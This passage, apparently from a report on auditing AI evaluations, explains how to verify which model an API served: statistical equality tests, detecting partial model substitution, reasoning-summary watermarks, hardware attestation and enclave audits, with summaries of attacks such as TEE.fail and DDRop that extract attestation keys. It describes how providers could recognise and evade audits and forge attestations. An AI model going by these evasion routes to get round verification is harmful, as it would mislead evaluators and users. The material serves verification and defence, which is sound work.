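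Suppose the prompt is "Name three colours". The trusted copy answers "red blue green" and "red blue yellow", which agree in two positions. The service answers "blue red green" and "blue red yellow", which also agree in two. Between the sets, the four pairs agree in 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5. Adding the two within-set figures and subtracting twice the between-set average gives 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If both sets came from the same model, answers would be about as similar between the sets as within them, and the result would be close to 0.

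Chance alone can push the result away from 0, so the auditor can shuffle the answers, split them into two new sets and recompute the result many times. If the real result is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ. This procedure wrongly flags an honest service about 5% of the time.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on differences they had created themselves. They used 25 prompts, each a snippet of Wikipedia to continue, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. With these 250 answers per model, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It distinguished different models every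 time, except within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% for some pairs.

### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run trusted copies for comparison. An endpoint passed if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version. The test flagged 11 of the 31. The researchers had set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so chance should account for less than one of these. Each audit cost under a dollar.

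The flagged endpoints included three of the four on Amazon Bedrock and all four at Perplexity. Microsoft's Azure and Together AI passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

Quantized weights, a watermark or a wrongly implemented sampling setting could each have caused a flag, so these results do not show that anyone served a different model. In terms of premise 2, "M answered" may have been true if it means that M's weights were used, but false if it means that they were used at full precision. The differences could still be large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, so Perplexity's users may not have cared much whether it counted as the same model.

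Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, found even more variation. Their method, IRIS, asks a service for random digits or strings and looks for patterns typical of each model in the replies. It distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software, so a difference detected by this test is not enough to show fraud.

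### Names, benchmarks and probabilities

The simplest test is to ask the model its name, but the answer is weak evidence because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. A provider can add "You are M" to the hidden system prompt, and a cheaper substitute will usually then give its name as M, so a correct answer should not reassure anyone. The real M can also get its name wrong if its training data contained many answers from another company's model, or if its developer chose the name after training. A wrong name is still a good reason to investigate further.

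Benchmark scores are harder to fake, but they can miss a substitute of similar ability. *Real Money, Fake Models* describes an unofficial reseller whose "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers that looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen scored 42.93%, so an auditor relying on that test would probably not have noticed the difference. Only a harder mathematics test separated the two models clearly, with scores of 14.44% and 3.33%.

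Cai and colleagues compared six methods for detecting when a provider serves a cheaper or quantized model, or randomly mixes a substitute into its traffic. The methods included asking the model for its name, running benchmarks, training classifiers to recognise a model's writing, and applying the test from *Model Equality Testing*. That test detected some of the substitutions and missed others. Checking the probabilities the model gives to each token offered stronger guarantees, but many services don't return those probabilities.

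A provider can also try to recognise the audit. Ten copies of the same prompt, or a long run of requests for random digits, don't look like ordinary use, and the provider could send those requests to M and everything else to a cheaper model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method meant to avoid such patterns. The auditor sends each ordinary-looking prompt to the service once, generates many answers to it with a trusted copy of M, and ranks the service's answer among them by the probability the copy assigns to each. If the service's answer came from M, every rank is equally likely. Over many prompts, too many answers at one end of the ranking would suggest that the service ran another model.

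### Why partial substitution is hard to detect

A provider that wants to avoid detection could send only some of its requests to the cheaper model. It would save less money, but the change would be much harder to find. If a fraction r of the answers comes from the substitute, the service's distribution is

(1 − r) × M's distribution + r × the substitute's distribution.

If a fraction r of the answers come from the cheaper model, the overall distribution differs from M's by r times the difference between the two models' distributions. In the earlier example, M picks 7 half the time and the cheaper model picks it 30% of the time. With r = 1, the share of 7s drops from 50% to 30%. With r = 0.1, it drops only to 48%.

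The auditor has to distinguish that drop from chance. In n answers, the share of 7s typically varies by about 0.5/√n. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the drop has to be about 2.5 times as large as this variation. Assuming the auditor already knows M's own share precisely, the number of answers needed is

n ≈ (2.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2r)² ≈ 39/r².

- For r = 1, the auditor needs about 39 answers.
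- For r = 0.1, the auditor needs about 3,900.

When the fraction is ten times smaller, the audit needs a hundred times as many answers. At r = 0.01, that would be about 390,000, which few customers would pay for.

Detecting a substitute takes fewer requests if some of its answers are ones that M would almost never give, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin call "tells". If half of the substitute's answers are tells, 6 requests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one when r = 1, and 60 are enough when r = 0.1. The number of requests needed grows as 1/r instead of 1/r². But to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 60 requests, M itself can give a tell in at most about 1 of 1,200 answers.

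Many pairs of commercial models come close to this favourable case. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin mixed answers from different models, they needed roughly 64 requests to separate honest from mixed traffic at r = 0.05, and 32 at r = 0.1. The practical version of their audit, which limits false alarms more strictly, used 80 requests to detect 30% substitution with an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs because the method couldn't separate them well enough. Many of the excluded pairs are close relatives, and a provider looking for a cheap and inconspicuous substitute would probably choose a close relative.

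### Separating a substitute from an honest host's settings

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addresses partial substitution and honest variation together. Honest hosts choose different temperatures, add their own system prompts, or penalise repeated words, often without documenting it. These choices tend to shift all the answers a little. A substitute model adds a few answers that look very odd for M, and the method tries to count those.

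The method runs M's weights over each answer and measures the surprise of each token, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability M gives it. Suppose that at some point M gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 10%. The surprise is 0.11 for "Paris" and 2.30 for "Lyon". M's own text would average 0.33 at that point, so "Lyon" is 1.98 more surprising than expected. The method adds up these differences over the whole answer and divides by their expected spread. An answer written by M should score near 0.

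The auditor doesn't know the host's temperature, so the method picks the one at which the scores for the whole batch average close to 0. This removes much of the shift that honest settings cause. The method then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by generating answers with M under 16 to 19 honest configurations and allowing for the worst of them. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models tested, the method flagged a batch only if more than 5 answers in 200 scored above 3.

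The researchers tried the method on 26 endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, both open-weight models. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any endpoint. They classed these endpoints as honest based on the hosts' documentation and a short probe, but nobody inspected the weights. To measure power, they generated answers with the claimed model and mixed in real answers from substitutes. The table gives the power for some of these mixtures at 200 requests.

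| Claimed model and length of answers | Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
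| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

These are very good results for an audit that costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on one GPU. At 10% substitution, power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations tested. The researchers also adapted the rank test and the test from *Model Equality Testing* to allow for the same honest configurations, and on short answers neither caught any of the main substitutes at 10%. Although the researchers have a new method to promote, their comparison is plausible, because a threshold loose enough to accept every honest host makes small changes hard for the older tests to detect.

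In the third row, the substitute is the previous release of the same model. The method detected it reasonably well when an outside host served it, but when the answers came from the developer's own platform, power never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests. The same substitute can therefore be easy or nearly impossible to detect, depending on how it is served.

The method also depends on a good list of honest settings. When the researchers left word penalties off the list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short answers. One host openly adds its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the auditor means by "the same model." Hosts with 4-bit weights passed audits with short answers, so the method wouldn't settle a dispute about precision.

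### A hidden pattern in reasoning summaries

If the provider cooperates, the model can carry a watermark that the auditor knows how to find. Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning next to the answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the watermark in that summary and leave the answer unchanged.

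For each model, the auditor secretly chooses about 30% of the vocabulary. A small set of added weights then makes the model more likely to use those tokens in summaries. An ordinary 200-token text would contain about 60 of them, give or take 6 or 7. If M's marked summaries of that length usually contain 90, the auditor can recognise most of the summaries by counting these tokens.

The researchers tested this on three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and one Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method detected on average 99.9% of substituted summaries for mathematics, 97.5% for general questions and 100% for code. The best of three classifiers that used only writing style averaged 87%, 54% and 75% in the same three areas. The tested models are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

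The mark survives deleted words and shuffled sentences, but translating the summary into another language and back cut detection to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. A cheat could also train a substitute model to imitate M's marked summaries. In the worst case, the auditor accepted 63% of these forgeries as M's.

The more basic problem is that only the summary carries the mark. A provider could write the answer with a cheap model and use M just for the summary, and the check would pass. The paper acknowledges this and says that certifying the answer would take a further link between the summary and the answer, or attestation. The method suits a provider that has agreed to an audit and wants to show good faith, but it is much less useful against one determined to cheat.

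### Closed models

Most of these tests need a trusted copy of the model, and outsiders don't have one for Claude Opus 4.7, the model in our evaluator's log entry. They could compare Bedrock's answers with answers from Anthropic's own service. Matching answers would be good evidence that both services run the same model, but would not show that it is the one Anthropic tested and described, because outsiders can't inspect the model behind Anthropic's service either.

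*Real Money, Fake Models* used official services as the reference in this way to check three unofficial resellers. The tool it used, LLMmap, sends chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. On six test endpoints where the researchers knew which model was running, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. Of the 24 real endpoints, 11 failed, and at those error rates they can't be mostly false alarms. Answers from "GPT-5" at two of the resellers were most similar to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

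A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee normal performance, though. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had fingerprints that matched the right model, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, against 83.82% for Google's own service. The study couldn't establish the cause. Fingerprints may also be forgeable. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work in which a weaker model learned to imitate another model's fingerprint.

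None of these figures estimates how often a large cloud provider substitutes one model for another. The count of 11 out of 31 Llama endpoints covers any kind of deviation, and the 11 out of 24 come from three resellers that the researchers chose partly for their popularity.

Without a second source to compare with, an auditor can only test for change over time. Gao and colleagues point out that the service's own earlier answers can be the reference. An auditor could save 250 answers in May, collect 250 more in July, and test whether the two sets differ. This could reveal an unannounced change, although a new system prompt might produce a difference as easily as new weights. The test can't show that the model in May was M, because a provider that had served the same substitute from the start would pass.

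### What a test adds to an audit log

An audit log records individual calls, whereas a black-box test gives evidence about the weights behind a batch of answers from a particular period. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing a test in one period doesn't establish that a service will stay the same afterwards. Passing also doesn't establish what the service did before, so a test of Bedrock today would give little evidence about which model ran on 30 May.

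The two kinds of evidence work best together if the evaluator plans ahead. Suppose it had tested an open-weight model and saved 200 prompts and answers with their request IDs. The log would show that the calls took place and when. Anyone with the weights could score the saved answers months later, because *API-TAIL* needs only the text. A reader would still have to trust that the evaluator hadn't generated the answers with its own copy of M, but the provider would no longer be the only source of evidence for premise 2.

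Even then, the test would rarely settle a question about one call. Legitimate settings can produce several odd answers in a batch of 200, so one odd answer is weak evidence of substitution, and a close relative of M could also give a normal-looking answer. If a test has ruled out substitution above 10%, but the report's main finding rests on a single answer attributed to M that identified a serious security flaw, another model could still have written that answer.

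Rerouting may not be random. OpenAI's rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, targeted suspected cyber activity. A test with Wikipedia snippets could have passed on the same day that the evaluator's security questions went to GPT-5.2. The best test prompts are therefore the questions in the evaluation itself.

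## What does hardware attestation prove about the software that ran?

Hardware attestation can prove that a machine started with particular software, as long as the reader trusts the company that signs the report. Audit logs and tests of a model's answers can't provide this evidence, because neither involves measuring the machine. Attestation is most useful to an evaluator that runs an open-weight model on rented machines, because it lets AWS or a chip maker vouch for part of what the evaluator claims.

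### How a machine reports its software

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out a common vocabulary for attestation. Their document, which engineers cite as RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, although this one is informational and not itself a standard. It has three main roles:

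- The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier checks the evidence.
- The relying party decides what to do with the verifier's result.

Here the rented machine is the attester, and the reader who doubts the evaluator's report is the relying party. The reader can also act as the verifier, or leave that job to someone with more expertise. If the evaluator picks the verifier and shows everyone the same result, readers have to trust that choice.

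A typical attestation works like this:

1. When the machine starts, a small piece of code that is very hard to change hashes the next program, the bootloader, and then runs it.
2. The bootloader hashes the core of the operating system before starting it, and each later layer can do the same for the next.
3. The machine adds each hash, or measurement, to a register that software can add to but can't overwrite.
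4. The verifier sends a nonce, which is an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
5. The platform signs the register's value together with the nonce.
6. The verifier checks the nonce, the signature and the chain of certificates behind the signing key. It then compares the register with a reference value, which someone computed in advance from software they had examined.

A certificate is a signed statement about who owns a key, and the last certificate in the chain belongs to a root that the verifier has already chosen to trust.

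The register usually belongs to a trusted platform module (TPM), a component that stores measurements and keys. To add a measurement, the TPM joins it to the register's old value and hashes the result. A toy version can replace the hash with the remainder after dividing by 97. If the register starts at 0 and the bootloader's hash is 21, the register becomes 21. The operating system's hash is 08, so the TPM divides 2108 by 97 and keeps the remainder, 71. The serving software's hash is 35, so the TPM divides 7135 by 97 and keeps 54, which is the value the verifier expects.

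If someone alters the operating system so that its hash is 09, the register goes to 72 and ends at 57 instead of 54. In this toy version, an attacker could restore the final value to 54 by also using serving software with the hash 32. A real hash function makes this impractical.

The nonce stops the evaluator from presenting an old report as a new one. If the report contains the reader's nonce, the platform must have signed it after the reader sent the nonce. But the measurements in the report may be weeks older than the signature, because the machine could have made them when it started.

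### Attesting a rented machine on AWS

AWS launched attestation for ordinary EC2 instances (its term for machines) on 23 September 2025. Customers could already configure an instance so that even their own administrators couldn't log in. But according to AWS (2025), customers couldn't verify that a running instance had that configuration.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes the process. The customer builds an "attestable" machine image and obtains its reference measurements, which cover all the software and settings in the image. The customer then starts an instance from that image with NitroTPM, a TPM that AWS provides through Nitro, the hardware and software that EC2 instances run on. The running instance can request a signed attestation document, and anyone with the reference measurements can compare them with those in the document.

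An evaluator could publish the recipe for its image along with the measurements. A reader could then inspect the software, rebuild the image and check that the measurements match, provided the build gives the same result every time.

AWS can also release a key only if the measurements match. Suppose a developer lends the evaluator unpublished weights for testing, on the condition that only agreed software handles them. The developer encrypts the weights, keeps the key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), and writes the reference measurements into the key's policy. When the evaluator's instance requests the key, it must attach its attestation document. KMS denies the request if the measurements differ, so a single changed driver would stop the test. If they match, KMS encrypts its reply with a public key from the document, and only the holder of the corresponding private key can read it.

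This is better than a report that someone might never check, because the instance can't decrypt the weights without passing the check. Passing the check still doesn't show that the instance used those weights to answer the test questions. The agreed software could decrypt them and then answer with another model, so the developer needs to read that software before agreeing to it.

According to AWS, customers can monitor attested requests to KMS in CloudTrail, so key requests also connect attestation to the audit log. A successful request on 30 May would be good evidence that an instance with matching measurements was running then, if the reader can establish what the key's policy required that day.

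### The document and the log entry for one machine

A CloudTrail entry for RunInstances and an attestation document can describe the same machine, but they contain mostly different information. The right-hand column follows the specification in AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*.

| | CloudTrail entry for RunInstances | Attestation document |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the machine | The caller's credentials and network address | Nothing |
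| Time | When the request completed | When the Nitro system created the document |
| Software | The image's ID | SHA-384 register values from the running instance |
| Protection against reuse | None from the reader | The verifier's nonce, if the request included one |
| Text from the customer | The parameters of the request | Up to 1,024 bytes of "user data" |
| Signature | CloudTrail signs an hourly list of file hashes | The Nitro system signs the document itself |

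The attestation document's main advantage is its measurements, which a reader can independently compute from the software, whereas an image ID is a name in AWS's records. The log is better for establishing who did what, so an evaluator should keep both.

The user data needs the same caution as a caller's metadata in CloudTrail. If a program on the instance writes "model: M" there, the Nitro system signs that text. The signature shows that the instance supplied the text, but whether the text is true depends on the program that wrote it.

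A matching document also doesn't show which machine the reader is connected to. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported research in which a client verified a genuine server but was silently diverted to a compromised one.

Checking an old attestation document takes extra care. AWS tells verifiers to confirm that every certificate in the chain is valid on the current date. The root certificate lasts 30 years, but others may expire much sooner, so a reader who checks a May document in October may have to test the certificates against the document's own date. AWS also tells verifiers to turn off checks against revocation lists, which normally identify certificates that are no longer trustworthy. An evaluator that expects doubts should have an independent party verify the document on the day it is issued and keep a record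 of the result.

### Who signs the report

AWS's own certificate authority signs NitroTPM documents. That is fine for a reader who doubts the evaluator, but much less helpful for one who doubts AWS, because AWS also built and operates the Nitro system.

Confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust", according to a slide in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, a talk by an AWS engineer (Wilson, 2026), and AWS gives customers reasons to trust it. AWS claims that no mechanism exists for its operators to access an instance or the data that customers send to a GPU, and it has put these restrictions in its service terms. In 2023 the security company NCC Group reviewed AWS's claims about the Nitro system, including the claim that no cloud employee can deploy code directly onto hosts. Wilson reports that NCC affirmed the claims. The review makes a rogue employee seem less of a worry, but it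 covered the system's design and can't show what a particular machine did three years later.

Chip makers offer an alternative in which the chip signs the evidence and the certificates lead back to Intel or AMD instead of the cloud provider. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts. Each of these machines is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the host's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) say TDX prevents the host's software from reading or modifying a customer's data directly, and give private AI inference as one use. AMD's security model also treats the motherboard's firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections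 with 'Fabricked'*.

AWS offers SEV-SNP on some instances, so its customers can sometimes choose whom to rely on, but they still have to rely on someone. Anyone who accepts an AMD report has to believe that AMD designed the chip properly and kept its keys safe.

None of this helps the evaluator in our original example, who called Claude Opus 4.7 through Bedrock. EC2 instance attestation covers instances that a customer starts, but AWS runs Bedrock's models in its own accounts. Even if AWS published NitroTPM documents for those machines, the documents would mainly guard against mistakes and rogue staff, because a company that had decided to deceive its customers could also sign false documents.

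### When the model runs on a GPU

Large models usually run on GPUs, so a report about the main processor alone leaves out the part of the machine that matters most.

AWS says that EC2 instance attestation works on instances with GPUs and other AI chips. The measurements include the GPU's driver because it is part of the image, but the attestation document has no separate field for evidence from the GPU. The reader has to trust AWS's statement that nobody can interfere with the GPU.

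Nvidia's GPU Confidential Computing adds evidence from the GPU. The GPU signs a report about its firmware and settings, with certificates that lead back to Nvidia, and exchanges encrypted data with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. RFC 9334 calls this arrangement a composite device. Each part produces its own evidence, and a lead attester collects it and sends it to the verifier. The reader has to trust two chip makers and needs assurance that both reports come from the same machine, because a genuine report from an idle GPU would not show what ran on an unprotected one.

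A valid GPU attestation report is good evidence that a real Nvidia chip was running known firmware with its protections on. It doesn't identify the AI model, because a program loads the weights later as data, and they have to be measured separately.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

Attestation works just as well for software that nobody has examined. If the evaluator's image contains a start-up program that downloads weights from an address in an online settings file, the measurement would match the reference value every time, even if the file pointed to M on Monday and a much smaller model on Tuesday. A reader could spot this problem by inspecting the program, but not from the measurement alone. AWS makes customers responsible for configuring their images, so its signature is not an endorsement of what the software does.

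Measurements can also go out of date. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues warn that a machine's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence. If an intruder exploits a bug to take over a running program at noon, the program's hash from that morning stays in the register, and an attestation document from three o'clock still matches. The best defence is to limit the ways an intruder can get in. AWS publishes a sample description of an image with no interactive access, so nobody, including the evaluator's own staff, can log in and change things. This makes a matching measurement much better evidence of what happened later, although bugs in the image remain a risk.

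Attestation is much better at detecting unintended software than at detecting bugs in the intended software. For example, a compiler bug made some of Anthropic's models drop their most likely token in 2025. Anthropic meant to use that compiler, so its hash would have matched the expected value and attestation would not have exposed the bug.

### Attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that the signing key stays secret. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could obtain the key. The table lists what each attack achieved, the access it needed and how the vendors replied. SGX, in the first two rows, is an older Intel technology that usually protects one program instead of a whole virtual machine.

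| Attack | Result | Access required | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Exposed SGX attestation keys | Physical | Intel: outside the scope of its protection |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Gave read and write access to SGX memory, which also put attestation keys at risk | Physical | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, and undermined Nvidia's GPU protection | Physical, plus control of the operating system's core | Intel: still out of scope |
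| Fabricked (April 2026) | Forged AMD SEV-SNP reports | Control of the host's firmware and software, but not physical | AMD: issued patches |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Forged Intel TDX reports, with more limited effects on AMD | Brief physical access, plus control of the server's software | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |

A stolen attestation key is worse than a leak of one customer's data because whoever holds it can sign any measurement they like, even on a machine with no protection. According to The Hacker News (2025), the TEE.fail researchers wrote that some of their keys came from fully updated machines in trusted status, so a verifier would have had no obvious reason for suspicion. SecurityWeek reported that they could also use such keys to defeat Nvidia's safeguards and run AI workloads without any TEE protections, so trust in an attested GPU depends on the security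 of the processor next to it.

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that it had stated this limit in 2021 and would not list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). According to SecurityWeek, the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix the problem. DDRop has no simple software fix either, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) also put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode.

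If the evaluator might be cheating, an attestation report from a rented machine is better evidence than the same report from a machine in the evaluator's own office. An evaluator that owns its server has physical access to it and can control the operating system, which is all the TEE.fail attack requires. An evaluator that rents a machine from AWS has no physical access to the server. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict control of physical access at the perimeter and at building entry, so a renter would probably need an accomplice inside.

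A cloud provider also has everything it needs to carry out such an attack. KU Leuven (2025) names data centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes for Battering RAM. The main attraction of chip makers' attestation was that customers wouldn't have to trust the provider, but for now they still have to trust it not to tamper with its servers physically. This takes less trust than accepting an ordinary log entry, because tampering requires deliberate work by people who could get caught.

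Fabricked is more worrying in one way, because a dishonest provider could have carried it out without anyone touching a server. AMD has fixed it, so a verifier should reject reports from AMD machines with firmware that predates the fix. For physical attacks, Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are protected. Owners can identify which platform certificates belong to them, and a verifier could then accept reports only from chips it knows are in a well-guarded building.

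The published results concern Intel, AMD and Nvidia, but not the keys that sign NitroTPM documents. This is only mild evidence in AWS's favour, because outsiders have had fewer chances to attack Nitro hardware. Researchers can buy an Intel or AMD server and take it apart, but most Nitro hardware is in AWS's own buildings.

### A mathematical proof about the hypervisor

Instances from different customers often share one physical machine, and a program called the hypervisor keeps them apart. A serious bug in the hypervisor might let another customer's instance alter the evaluator's software after AWS had measured it.

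AWS has proved mathematically that part of its hypervisor works as intended. That part, the Nitro Isolation Engine, controls all access to the memory of virtual machines, including access by the rest of the hypervisor. AWS announced it in late 2025 and released it in 2026 with its Graviton5 processor. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof establishes that no unauthorised party can read or modify a virtual machine's private data, that the verified operations match their specification, and that the code has no memory errors or crashes. Unlike testing, a proof covers every case within its assumptions.

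The work is impressive. Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, which a program called Isabelle/HOL has checked. The proof has clear limits, though:

- It covers the main operations for creating, running and shutting down a virtual machine, along with some others. It doesn't yet cover the management of PCI devices, which is how servers normally connect GPUs.
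- It assumes that the hardware and the compiler for Rust, the engine's programming language, work correctly. Someone who tampers with the hardware breaks that assumption, so the proof offers no defence against physical attacks.
- It applies only to Graviton5 instances. The eight-GPU H100 machine from earlier uses a different processor, so an evaluator testing a large model there gets no benefit from it.

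Readers also have to rely on AWS to run the hypervisor version that it proved correct, because the attestation document contains an ID for the hypervisor module that issued it but no hash of the hypervisor's code. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. Experts could then check the proofs, but they would still have to trust AWS that the machine hosting the evaluator's instance was running that code.

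## Can attestation be tied to one model and one answer?

Attestation can be tied to one model and one answer if the measured software also checks the weights, receives the question directly and signs the answer. Ordinary attestation does none of this by itself, so a server that can run twenty models could produce the same attestation document whichever one it loads.

Researchers have closed this gap for a small open-weight model. Our evaluator used Claude Opus 4.7 through Bedrock, where only AWS could close it.

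### From an approved machine to a particular answer

Suppose the evaluator rents a machine, runs an open-weight model M on it, and wants to convince a doubtful reader that M wrote a certain answer. It could publish the source code of a serving program that works like this:

1. The program contains the SHA-256 hash of M's weights. When it starts, it loads the weights into memory, hashes them and stops if the hash is wrong.
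2. It generates two pairs of keys in protected memory, one for encryption and one for signing, and puts the public keys in its attestation document.
3. The reader checks the document and uses the public encryption key to send a question that only the program can read.
4. The program runs M on the question and signs a statement with the hashes of the weights, the question and the answer.

Each part stops a different kind of cheating. If the program didn't check the weights, the evaluator could give it a smaller model. If the encrypted connection ended outside the attested machine, the evaluator could put an ordinary server in front of that machine, use it to answer the questions with a cheap model, and leave M idle. If the answers weren't signed, the evaluator could run M and then edit the transcript.

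The evaluator could instead build the weights into the machine image, so that the platform measures them with everything else. That is simpler to explain, but each new model would need a new image and new reference values.

Some commercial services already handle the connection this way. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes a confidential virtual machine that serves the attestation document, runs the customer's workload and is where the client's encrypted connection ends.

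The reader still has to know that the program runs M to produce the answer it signs. A program that signed M's hash next to an answer copied from a website would pass every cryptographic check, so someone has to read the source code, as with any attested software.

### A benchmark inside an enclave

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system like this. They wanted to let a company prove how its model scored on a safety benchmark without revealing the weights to anyone or seeing the auditor's test questions. The system runs in AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are small isolated virtual machines that take some of the memory and processor cores of a rented machine and have no permanent storage.

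The protocol has three parts:

1. **Preparation.** This part is optional. The company sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which makes a quantized copy and publishes an attestation linking the hashes of the original and the copy.
2. **Audit.** The company sends encrypted weights to a new enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. Both check the enclave's attestation first. The enclave runs the tests and produces an attestation that links the hashes of the model, the code and the questions to one overall result, which goes into a public log.
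3. **Use.** When the company later serves the model, an enclave hashes the weights it receives and stops if they aren't the audited ones. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the model, the question and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), a summarisation test, and ToxicChat, which they used to measure how often it gave toxic answers. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

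| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper reports that its benchmarks cost 2.2 times as much as processor inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. The first figure agrees with the prices in the table (5.80 ÷ 2.61 is about 2.2). The second is misleading because it compares the ordinary processor, rather than the enclave, with the GPU (2.61 ÷ 0.12). The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 ÷ 0.12).

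Most of that cost comes from running without a GPU, since Nitro Enclaves can't use one. The enclave itself only about doubles the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they haven't built one.

At these speeds, a 356-token answer, like the one in AWS's sample stream-completion event, would take more than three minutes in the enclave and less than two seconds on the GPU. A test that generated a million tokens in the enclave would cost $58 but take more than six days. The prototype is therefore practical for benchmarks with short answers, but not for tasks in which a model writes and runs code for hours.

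The accuracy figures also show why the choice of weights matters. The 4-bit model scored almost the same inside and outside the enclave. The 16-bit model on the GPU scored 7.5 percentage points higher, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its precision and a different input length limit. The preparation step can prove that the 4-bit copy came from the original, but not that both would get the same score, so a company that publishes an attested result for the copy should say that the result is for the copy.

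### What an attested audit could do for the evaluator

If Anthropic had agreed to such an audit on 30 May, it would have sent Opus 4.7's encrypted weights to an attested machine, and the evaluator would have sent its questions. A model of that size would presumably need GPUs, so the prototype couldn't have run it, but the protocol would be the same.

The published attestation would have tied the evaluator's result to one set of weights. That supports premise 2, that M answered, and premise 3, that the results came from those answers. Readers wouldn't have to trust the evaluator on either premise, but they would still have to trust the company that signs the attestation, which is AWS in the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several vendors' hardware so that each reader can choose which vendor to trust. However, a flaw in any one of those systems could leak the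 weights and the questions.

Three gaps would remain:

- A hash doesn't come with a name. Anthropic would have to state publicly that this hash belongs to Opus 4.7.
- The result would describe the audited weights and not what Bedrock's customers get. To cover them, Bedrock would have to implement the third part of the protocol and attest each answer.
- The evaluator might hide bad results. An enclave can reach the outside world only through the machine that hosts it, and the protocol doesn't defend against someone who blocks its messages. An evaluator that ran five audits could let only the best one reach the public log.

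Readers would also see only a hash of the questions, so they couldn't tell whether the test was hard. They would need a regulator or another trusted person who had read the questions to vouch for them.

### A receipt for each answer

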